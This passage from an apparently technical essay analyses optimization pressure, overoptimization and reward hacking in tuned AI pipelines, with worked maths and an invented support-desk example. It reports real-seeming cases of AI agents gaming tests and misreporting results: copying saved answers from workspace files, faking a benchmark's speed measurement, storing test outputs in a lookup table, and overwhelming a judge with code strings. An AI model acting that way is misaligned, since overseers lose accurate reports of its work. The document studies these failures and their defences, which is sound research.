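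Divergence is also an unreliable way to compare the pressure that different methods exert, because a small change aimed at the score can matter more than a large one unrelated to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, and it advises against using divergence to compare the two.

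### Information taken from the evaluation data

Now suppose that the company has 50 whole pipelines that are all exactly 70% accurate, and tests each on 200 cases. Luck alone will spread the scores out, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 50 independent normal draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 77%, which is 7 points too high, and will fall back to 70% in use.

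Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on this winner's bias:

$$\text{bias} \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

Here σ is the standard error, and I is the mutual information between the noise in the scores and the choice of winner, which measures how much of the choice the noise explains. With 50 equally good candidates and independent errors, noise explains all of it and I is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The limit on the bias is then 9 points, a little above the actual bias of 7. If one pipeline really is much better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise, so I and the bias both shrink. Choosing at random among the top five instead of taking the best lowers the limit to 7 points, and quantilizers apply a similar idea.

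The errors are rarely independent, because companies usually run every candidate on the same cases. A hard batch lowers all 50 scores together, which doesn't help any candidate win. Only the cases on which pipelines disagree can separate them. If each pair of pipelines disagrees on 20% of the cases, the winner's bias falls from about 7 points to about 5. If each pair disagrees on 5%, the bias falls to about 2.5.

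Winner's bias makes the company overestimate the chosen pipeline, but the pipeline itself is still 70% accurate. The calculation also covers only luck in the choice of test cases. A metric that counts customers who give up as successes will overrate a pipeline that discourages customers, no matter which test cases are chosen or how many.

### A prompt search, a harness search and a year of live tests

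The table applies the measures to searches by GEPA, Meta-Harness and HarnessFlow, treating the candidates in each as independent draws.

| Search | Candidates | Bits | Divergence, at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA on HotpotQA | Up to 22 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Typical Meta-Harness run | About 60 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Meta-Harness rerun in *HERO* | 12 to 33 | 3.6 to 5.0 | 2.3 to 3.6 |
| HarnessFlow, one benchmark | 16 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

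The GEPA figure is an estimate. Agrawal and colleagues used 6,871 rollouts on HotpotQA, enough to validate at most 22 candidates if every one that passed the three-task test ran on 300 validation tasks. That count excludes rejected rewrites, although rejecting them was also selection. *HERO* (2026), which reran Meta-Harness as a comparison, generated three harnesses per round for 4 to 11 rounds.

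HarnessFlow's results can be checked for winner's bias. Hong and colleagues scored the original harness and up to 15 rewrites on about 100 validation tasks per benchmark and chose the best. The winners averaged 74.2% on those tasks and 69.5% on separate test tasks, a drop of 4.7 points. If the candidates' errors had been independent, the bias could have been about 8 points. The drop was probably smaller because the candidates overlapped, though the test tasks may also have been slightly harder or easier.

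A year of live tests exerts much more pressure than a single choice among finished versions, because each winner becomes the starting point for the next test. A company that runs 100 A/B tests and ships every change that scores better has picked one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible products, which is 100 bits of selection, while choosing the best of 100 finished versions is only 6.6 bits. The YouTube agents of Wang and colleagues run about 100 experiments a week, though not all on live users.

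Most of those 100 bits may be noise. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that true effects centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points and each test's noise is equally large. A quarter of the decisions are then wrong, and each test gives only about 0.19 bits about whether the change helps. The measured gains of the shipped changes add up to 5.6 points, but the true improvement is 2.8 points.

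### Why counting trials understates the pressure

The table's assumption of independent draws is wrong for any search whose proposer learns. If one random edit in a thousand would fix the way a support pipeline handles refunds, random search would need about 1,000 trials to find one, which is 10 bits of selection. A coding agent that reads the failed conversations might write the fix on its third attempt. Counting trials gives 1.6 bits, but the fix is just as rare among random edits. The other 8.4 bits came from the failed conversations and the knowledge already in the agent's model.

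Richer feedback lets each trial give the search more information. A total score on 200 cases has 201 possible values, so it carries at most 7.7 bits. A list of which cases failed carries up to 200 bits, and full traces can contain every question along with clues to its answer. This fits the earlier Meta-Harness result, in which full traces helped far more than code and scores alone.

Counting trials also understates the pressure exerted by a search that starts with knowledge from earlier searches. *MoMHa* (2026) adapts Meta-Harness by giving the agent notes on each domain, so it doesn't have to spend its first rounds working out the domain's conventions from traces. A search with such notes needs fewer trials.

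The limit on winner's bias also loosens when an agent writes its own code. With 50 fixed pipelines, the mutual information I can't exceed ln 50. But the agent could have produced any of an enormous number of harnesses, and its choice among them depends on the data it has read. In the extreme case, it stores the answers to all 200 cases and the harness scores 100%. If the harness is still 70% accurate elsewhere, the bias is 30 points after a single trial. Russo and Zou showed that information adds up over the steps of such an adaptive search, so each round of feedback can raise the limit on the bias. This is why Lee and colleagues keep test results from the proposer, and why a test set that guides repeated decisions stops being a clean test.

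### Overoptimization curves

Pressure becomes harmful when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in 2022, using reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

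With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The α term describes the early gains, and the β term describes the loss from optimizing further. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is 6.25 nats or roughly 1,400 candidates, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 (about 10 nats).

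Larger proxy models had smaller β, so they withstood more pressure. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller one's. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead of divergence, which suggests that the rise in proxy score is a better measure of pressure than divergence when comparing methods.

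*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same RL formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when there is no explicit score to exploit.

True quality may not fall, however. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as best-of-n draws more candidates, true quality must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call their theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but it allows for steady improvement. A company with an independent measure of quality can therefore look for a single turning point and stop there.

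The most recent work asks how much pressure a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, they prove that the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

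where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra pressure can't raise the limit. Even with p at its maximum of 1, 1,000 comparisons support no more than 7.6 nats. Because of the logarithm, a company must roughly square its feedback to double the pressure it can usefully apply, and that raises the gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest proxy's peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than its square root when the comparisons were noisy. The experiments are strong evidence that extra feedback brings steeply diminishing returns,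 but weaker evidence for the square-root form.

In the support company's pipeline, the counterpart to M is the stock of scored tickets, and the candidates are prompts or harnesses, not single answers. The curves probably keep their general shape in this setting, though the constants will probably differ.

### When errors in the proxy make pressure harmful

Whether a curve turns down depends on the kind of error in the proxy. In the simplest case, the proxy is the true value V plus an unrelated error X, and both follow normal distributions. For each point the proxy rises, the true value rises on average by

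$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

If the error varies as much as the true value, half of every apparent gain is real, as in the year of live tests. More pressure still helps, but less than it seems to. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute their falling curves mainly to optimization pushing answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because this held for every length in its training data.

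Heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can remove the gain from optimizing it. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme one falls more slowly than any exponential, so a few cases can outweigh all the others. An extremely high proxy score is then more likely to come from one enormous error than from a good result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that, under such errors, some systems reach arbitrarily high proxy scores with almost no divergence from the system they started from, while being no more useful.

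Suppose the support company tunes for revenue, and an accounting fault credits $10 million to each reply of a certain kind. Before tuning, the drafter writes such a reply once in a million tickets. If tuning raises that to once in a thousand, measured revenue rises by about $10,000 per ticket. The tuned drafter's divergence from the original is only about 0.006 nats, so a limit on divergence wouldn't stop it. A metric such as the share of tickets that stay closed can't fail in this way, since no single ticket can count for more than one.

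If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the limit on divergence keeps raising the true value. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense raised the scores only slightly, even with large divergence. But the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true quality.

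Dependence can help or hurt. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend earlier work in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separated the weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from the strong form, where it does harm. For normal variables, with variance a for the goal, variance b for the error and covariance c between them, a strongly optimized proxy of size m comes with a goal of about

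$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where the goal varies more than the error, and in that case the goal keeps rising. The fraction turns negative when c is below −a, which requires an error that varies more than the goal and is largest where the goal is lowest. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by a quarter of a point for every point of apparent progress. A support metric could behave like this if it most overstates the success of replies that make customers give up.

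A proxy can also leave out aspects of quality even if it measures the others accurately. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of quality and puts too little into those that don't affect its score. They argue that adding tools makes this worse because every pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, four tools create 10 aspects to check (one for each tool and one for each pair), and 20 tools create 210. A company that checks two aspects per tool would cover 80% of them with four tools and 19% with 20. The argument compares the tuned agent with an ideal one, so it doesn't show that tuning makes the agent worse than it was before.

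### Pressure through weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) argues that training weights is not always the most dangerous way to apply pressure, nor editing prompts always the safest, although people sometimes assume so.

Ranking methods by how far they can move behaviour is partly justified. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width W, a system at divergence D from its starting point can add at most W√(D/2) to the gap between proxy and true score. With W = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats allows an extra gap of 0.1. At the 2.9 nats of best-of-50, the formula allows 1.2, which sets no limit because the gap can't grow by more than 1 anyway. If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst case is also at least as bad. But an actual search may never find that worst case, and a cap on prompt length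 doesn't cap divergence, because one line can change every reply.

Wahi's numerical example shows how little the distance alone reveals. A system can give five possible outputs, and two faulty proxies score them.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
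| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two outputs that are rare at the start, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The average true quality at the start is 0.309.

Under proxy A, the chance that the best-of-n winner scores no higher than c is 0.96ⁿ, because c, b and a together have a starting probability of 0.96. The same method works for the other outputs.

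| Candidates | Proxy A score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| 50 | 0.922 | 0.398 |
| 4,096 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

With eight candidates, selection mostly returns the good output c. With 50 it mostly returns d, and with thousands it almost always returns e. Under proxy B there is no good range. Even choosing the better-scoring of two candidates raises the proxy from 0.75 to 0.85 and cuts true quality to 0.179, at a divergence of less than 0.2 nats.

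Wahi represents weight training by a method that can change all five probabilities freely, and prompting by one that can only tilt them in a fixed direction, up to a set limit. Under proxy A, the flexible method peaks at a true quality of 0.666 and falls to 0.398 at the strongest setting tested, while the prompt-like method ends at 0.603 because its limits keep it from concentrating on e. Under proxy B, the prompt-like method ends at a true quality of 0.042 despite a proxy score of 0.870, because the proxy's error lies in the direction the method can move. A constrained method is therefore safer only if its constraints happen to keep it away from the proxy's errors.

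The example contains no language model, and real prompts don't tilt probabilities along a single line. It refutes a universal ranking of the methods, but it can't show how often each one goes wrong in practice.

Real pipelines also combine the methods, and their effects can multiply. Suppose a new prompt raises the frequency of a trick that fools the checker from one reply in 1,000 to one in 20. If the company then drafts 50 replies per ticket and sends the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one draft contains the trick rises from 5% to 92%. The best-of-n formula measures divergence only from the newly prompted drafter, so it leaves out the prompt's contribution, and adding the KL divergences of the two steps doesn't generally give the total. If the company later trains the drafter on the replies it sent, the trick passes into the weights and no longer depends on the prompt or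 the 50 drafts.

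## How optimizers learn to game the metric

An outer loop can exploit a flaw in its metric without any part of the loop representing the flaw. It only has to try a change that happens to benefit from the flaw and keep that change because the score went up. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and distinguishes two kinds of failure, satisfying a badly specified reward and breaking a limit that the designers thought they had imposed. Tuned pipelines do both, and the flaw can be in the judge that grades the results, the test data or the measurement code.

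### The judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways that scoring failed while automatic prompt optimizers ran in production for several months. One of the tuned agents had to decide whether a contract clause broke company policy, mark the offending words and explain the problem. A language model then judged whether the explanation matched a human reviewer's.

The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses. Some of the rise may have come from correct explanations that the judge had previously failed because they lacked its usual phrases. The numbers are rough because most of Wahi's test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each pass rate came from a single run.

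### The data

Other agents in the same project had tools for reading files, and their workspace still held the results of earlier evaluations. The agents found the expected answer for the current case in those results and copied it word for word. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. With the files removed and the tools switched off, the same system scored 68.1%. Part of that drop may be because the agents also used the tools for legitimate work.

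A mistake in the test set exposed the copying. One case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of policy. Nobody could reach that answer by reading the contract, yet the agents passed the case.

An outer loop can make a trick like this permanent. Wahi's optimizer three times proposed a prompt that told the agent to read files or run commands, and an automatic check rejected it each time. Without the check, such a prompt would have looked like a large improvement if it had led agents to the saved answers.

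Faulty data can also do damage when no agent seeks it out. A program that imported human decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever particular text was missing from the record, so it labeled one agreement "compliant" even though the agreement lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost marks for it, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

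### The measuring code

*InferenceBench* (2026) gives a coding agent one graphics processor and two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible. The agent may change almost anything, but the finished server must keep at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions.

One submitted server reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second, which no such hardware can reach. The agent had tampered with the way the benchmark measured speed. The server passed the accuracy test by the smallest possible margin, with 122 correct answers against a threshold of 121.6, which was based on the original model's 128. Speed and accuracy had separate tests, so a server could answer the questions properly and still fake its speed.

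A second AI agent inspected every run for cheating and flagged 11 of 180. When people audited 50 of the runs, they found one violation that the agent had missed and no false alarms. Longer time limits didn't help. Two of the three models tested with up to eight hours did slightly worse than with two hours, partly because more of their runs failed or broke the rules.

Scoring code can also reward a change that no person or model intended as a trick. In a second loop, Wahi tuned a judge to rate code from 1 to 5 as human engineers would. One rewrite replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 every time. A constant 3 was closer to the engineers' ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the placeholder prompt,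 and only a human audit caught the problem.

### How often it happens

The largest counts come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an early version of the SpecBench benchmark. Three language models each improved code over 100 steps of tree search. The search used only a proxy score, and the researchers also ran a more realistic test that the search had no access to.

| | Kernel optimization | Algorithmic optimization |
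|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 routines that run on graphics processors | 10 problems such as scheduling and packing |
| Proxy score | Speed of the routine on its own | Result on a few public cases |
| Realistic test | Speed of training a whole model that uses the routine | Result on the full set of cases |
| Proxy gain without a real gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

On the kernel tasks, the gap between success on the proxy and success on the realistic test grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This is the same pattern as in the overoptimization curves, with search steps in place of divergence. The paper also calls the 57.8% a rate of gaming, which is hard to reconcile with the 73.8%, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

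These figures count outcomes regardless of their cause. A routine can become faster without any gaming and still not speed up training if training spends little time on it. The researchers also counted a kernel as gamed if it failed the realistic test completely. The counts are therefore good evidence that a proxy score overstates progress, but weaker evidence of deliberate cheating.

### SpecBench

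Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, then built a benchmark for larger programs. It has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set combines the same features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a correct program passes both sets. The measure is

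$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each s is the share of tests passed.

Nearly every agent scored close to 100% on the visible tests, while hidden scores varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between the two scores averaged 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for choosing which versions to build on. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, exceeded only by the worst tenth of runs, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only a fifth of the variation.

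The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognized each test and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the outer loop selected the lookup table over it.

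Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, but part of it is probably lack of skill, since weaker models had larger gaps and may be able to build the parts of a program but not the whole.

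### Gaming spread across components

The database shows that each part can pass its tests while the whole fails. A pipeline could game its metric the same way, with no single part at fault. In an invented example, customers write to the support pipeline about charges they don't recognize, and the outer loop keeps any change that raises the share of tickets that stay closed.

| Component | Its specification | What the search changes | Result |
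|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Choose a label that staff would accept | Unclear complaints get "billing question" instead of "billing dispute" | The retriever fetches a page that explains charges, not the page on claiming money back |
| Drafter | Answer accurately and ask for any details needed | Each reply asks for an order number and a bank statement before the customer writes again | Reopening the ticket takes effort |
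| Checker | Delete anything the retrieved page doesn't support | It applies the rule more strictly | The offer of a phone call disappears, because the page doesn't mention one |

The customer gets a polite, accurate answer that asks them to do something but offers no way to get a refund. Some give up, and their tickets count as successes. The stricter checker would have done no harm if the system had used the page on disputes, which gives the phone number. The router's new label would have done less harm if the phone offer had remained. Each of the three components would pass its own tests, so the company could see the problem only by tracking a disputed charge to its outcome, for example by calling customers who stopped replying.

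An outer loop that changes one component at a time might never find this combination, because the router's change alone could make more customers write back. A loop that tests combinations of prompts, as MIPRO does, or merges successful versions, as GEPA can, has a better chance of finding it.

The closest observed cases come from teams of coding agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how a testing program works, then trained them by reinforcement learning on a version of that program with known loopholes. The models learned to cheat, for example by ending the test early with a success signal. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty test and failed a strict one.

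They then made one of these trained coders the planner for 13 other models without that training. The planner wrote its advice in ordinary language, and the other models wrote the code. With an untrained planner, the coders cheated on at most 1% of problems. With the trained planner, they cheated on between 2.0% and 40.9% when it could revise its plans after each attempt. The planner had learned to cheat as a coder, so the behavior carried over to a new role as well as to other models.

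The rest of the team could reinforce the problem. In another test, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coders after seeing their past work and test results. Several orchestrators gave more tasks to the cheating coder than to an honest version of the same model, although the orchestrators themselves didn't cheat. An orchestrator that assigns work by past scores is a small outer loop, and it can spread gaming simply by relying on those scores. When a final agent combined four coders' answers, cheats survived mainly on tasks where no honest answer had passed.

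In these experiments, gaming spreads from one bad component that the researchers created on purpose. The support illustration has no such component. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) adds indirect evidence that longer chains of work give more room for gaming. Agents rarely exploited tasks of one or two steps but exploited five-step tasks far more often.

### The argument that gaming is an equilibrium

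*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if one way of behaving can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Almost all proxies for complicated work would meet this definition, but an optimizer may never reach the flaw. Wang and Huang make the stronger claim that optimization always leads to gaming when the evaluation doesn't cover every aspect of quality.

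They adapt a result from economics, published by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, that employees shift effort from work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. Quality has more than one aspect.
2. The evaluation covers only some of them.
3. The system responds to its evaluation.
4. The system has limited effort to spend.

If aspect i is really worth wᵢ and the evaluation rewards it by rᵢ, the system behaves as if the aspect were worth

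$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives behaviour instead of the real goal. Aspects the evaluation doesn't measure lose the largest share of their weight. A system does best when the last unit of effort brings the same return everywhere, so it spends less effort on those aspects than it should.

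The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how much quality is lost. Suppose two aspects of support work matter equally, such as closing tickets and telling customers about refunds they are owed, but only the first affects the score, with r = w = 1. If each aspect improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, effort is proportional to the square of the weight.

| λ | Effort spent on refunds | Loss of true quality |
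|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

Every row falls short of the ideal 50%, as the theorem requires. But the loss can be trivial or severe depending on λ, so a company needs to know its value. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a system's behaviour with and without evaluation, but they report no measurements.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Wang and Huang argue that even a judge that assesses a whole run at once leaves nearly all of quality uncontrolled, because a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge. This confuses the number of scores with what they take into account. In their own model, the true goal is a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects, so a judge that reported this sum would cause no distortion. Wahi makes a similar point in the comparison of weights, selection and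 prompts, noting that one score can rank results perfectly for a given task. The argument therefore holds only if the evaluation leaves something out or weighs it wrongly. In practice most evaluations do, but this doesn't follow from their having few outputs.

Aspects of quality may also be linked. For example, a support desk that retrieves the right page will close more tickets and mention more refunds. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, though some distortion remains unless the measured aspects fully capture the others. They also accept that the argument fails where evaluation covers every aspect of quality, as a formal proof of correctness might.

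A compiler outside the main SpecBench experiments fits their account well. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and its developers tested it against a suite of more than 900 programs, all valid. It passed the whole suite but scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests, where almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Nobody had measured that ability, and the compiler largely lacked it. Its gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task, but half of the hidden tests came from the developers' suite.

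Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proving it, that above some level of capability a system will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. An early example of this appears in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents. During reinforcement learning, an agent put increasingly complex strings of code into its outputs until they overwhelmed the language model judging them, which then passed wrong answers. The developers stopped this by adding one general check on style.

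### The argument that gaming is a fixable fault

That repair supports the opposing view that gaming is a measurement fault engineers can find and correct. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) holds that strengthening a test program can deal with agents that exploit its weaknesses. The paper excludes developers who deliberately leak answers to their agents, since no change to the test program can stop them.

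In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tighter controls cut the share of runs with exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8% against 83.2%, a difference well within chance). Protecting the evaluation helped most, followed by limiting file access. Developers now build similar defences into training. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers tested each submission in a separate environment and deleted project history that might reveal the answer. A second model examined passing submissions, and those it judged to be successful hacks earned no reward.

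A stricter evaluator can also reject good work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses agents' successful exploits to guide repairs to the test program, then checks that an honest solution can still pass. In Hu and colleagues' teams, a separate reviewing agent cut the number of cheats that got through, in several cases to almost none. But even the best reviewers rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

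Asking the optimizer to monitor itself worked less well. In the early version of SpecBench, one variant had the agent review its own search for signs of gaming whenever the proxy improved. Gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithmic ones. Adding visible tests that combined features also had mixed results in SpecBench itself, where the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for one database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

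*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why better evaluators work in some cases and not others. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A language model marked each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should satisfy. They ran the experiment with a weak marker and with a strong one, and a panel of three more capable models then checked the marks.

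With the weak marker, the share of newly won medical points that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong marker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all runs, the strong marker wrongly gave credit about a seventh as many times as the weak one.

Even with the strong marker, training made the answers worse overall. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. The strong marker still reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95 on a seven-point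 scale. Each version was trained only once, and the final judges were language models.

When a marker misapplies its rubric, engineers can largely fix the problem by using a better marker. A better marker doesn't help when the rubric omits something important, and the gap remains until someone notices it. At the support desk, a better checker would catch more replies that misstate the refund policy, but it still wouldn't count the customers who gave up, because the company never set it up to do so.

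## Where goal-directedness sits in an optimized pipeline

If anything at the invented support desk has the goal of closing tickets, it could be the search that changed the pipeline, the frozen pipeline that resulted, or the pipeline together with a search that keeps running. A goal that exists only in the search stops having effects once the company stops tuning, while a goal in the frozen pipeline is present wherever the company installs that pipeline.

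The table applies three tests to each candidate.

| Test | The search | The frozen pipeline | The pipeline with a running search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Yes | Only where a component learns of the change | Yes, after some rounds |
| Does it search for ways to score? | Yes, by design | Only if its code or weights contain such a search | Yes |
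| Does it pursue the outcome in conditions it was not tuned on? | Only if someone runs it again | Mostly no, though its habits carry over | Yes, after some rounds |

### Changing what actions do

The causal test comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Its example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right but slips the wrong way on ice a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Trying to go right reaches the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left reaches it 30% of the time. If the experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, the figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is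 not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if an engineer rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

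Suppose the tuned drafter ends each reply by asking customers to write again only if the problem persists, which lowers the number of reopened tickets. The company then redesigns its emails, putting a large "reopen" button beside this line, and the line now increases reopened tickets. The frozen pipeline keeps writing the line, though rerunning the search under the new design would remove it.

Language models complicate this result because they can adapt to facts in their prompts without any change in their weights. If a help page now lists a web form as the only way to reopen a ticket, the drafter will send customers to the form. It does this to answer the customer's question, not to improve the metric. To test whether the drafter also adapts to improve the metric, the company could add a note to its prompt that customers rarely write again after being asked for a bank statement. A drafter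 that pursued closed tickets would start asking for bank statements. This seems more likely if an optimizer has written the metric into the prompt, as GEPA partly did with a judge's scoring rules.

The causal method can also separate a system's goals from its means. Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from everything it affects and check whether the system still responds to changes in it. Suppose the support company's search keeps adding refund information because informed customers don't reopen their tickets. If the company changed the score so that refund information no longer affected it, nothing would lead the search to keep adding that information, which would show that informing customers was only a means.

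Testing components one at a time can miss a goal that they serve together. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic is trained only for accuracy, so an analyst who treated it as the sole agent would conclude that nothing in the system tries to influence the world. Yet together the critic and actor choose actions for their rewards. *Optimas* has a similar structure, since each component is trained to score well on a local reward model that predicts the final score. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables may determine whether their method finds an agent, so a company needs to test the whole pipeline as well as its parts.

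They also re-examine a proposal to make recommender systems safer by having them maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. Such a system can still have an incentive to change people's opinions if the model learned from past clicks, because a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and then the recommendations. Tuning a pipeline on stored support tickets has the same weakness if the company refreshes the store every month with tickets that the tuned pipeline handled, because the pipeline's influence on its customers then affects the score.

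### Searching inside the product

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap holds water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. When a search produces something that itself searches, the paper calls the product a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". Its objective may differ from the one used to select it.

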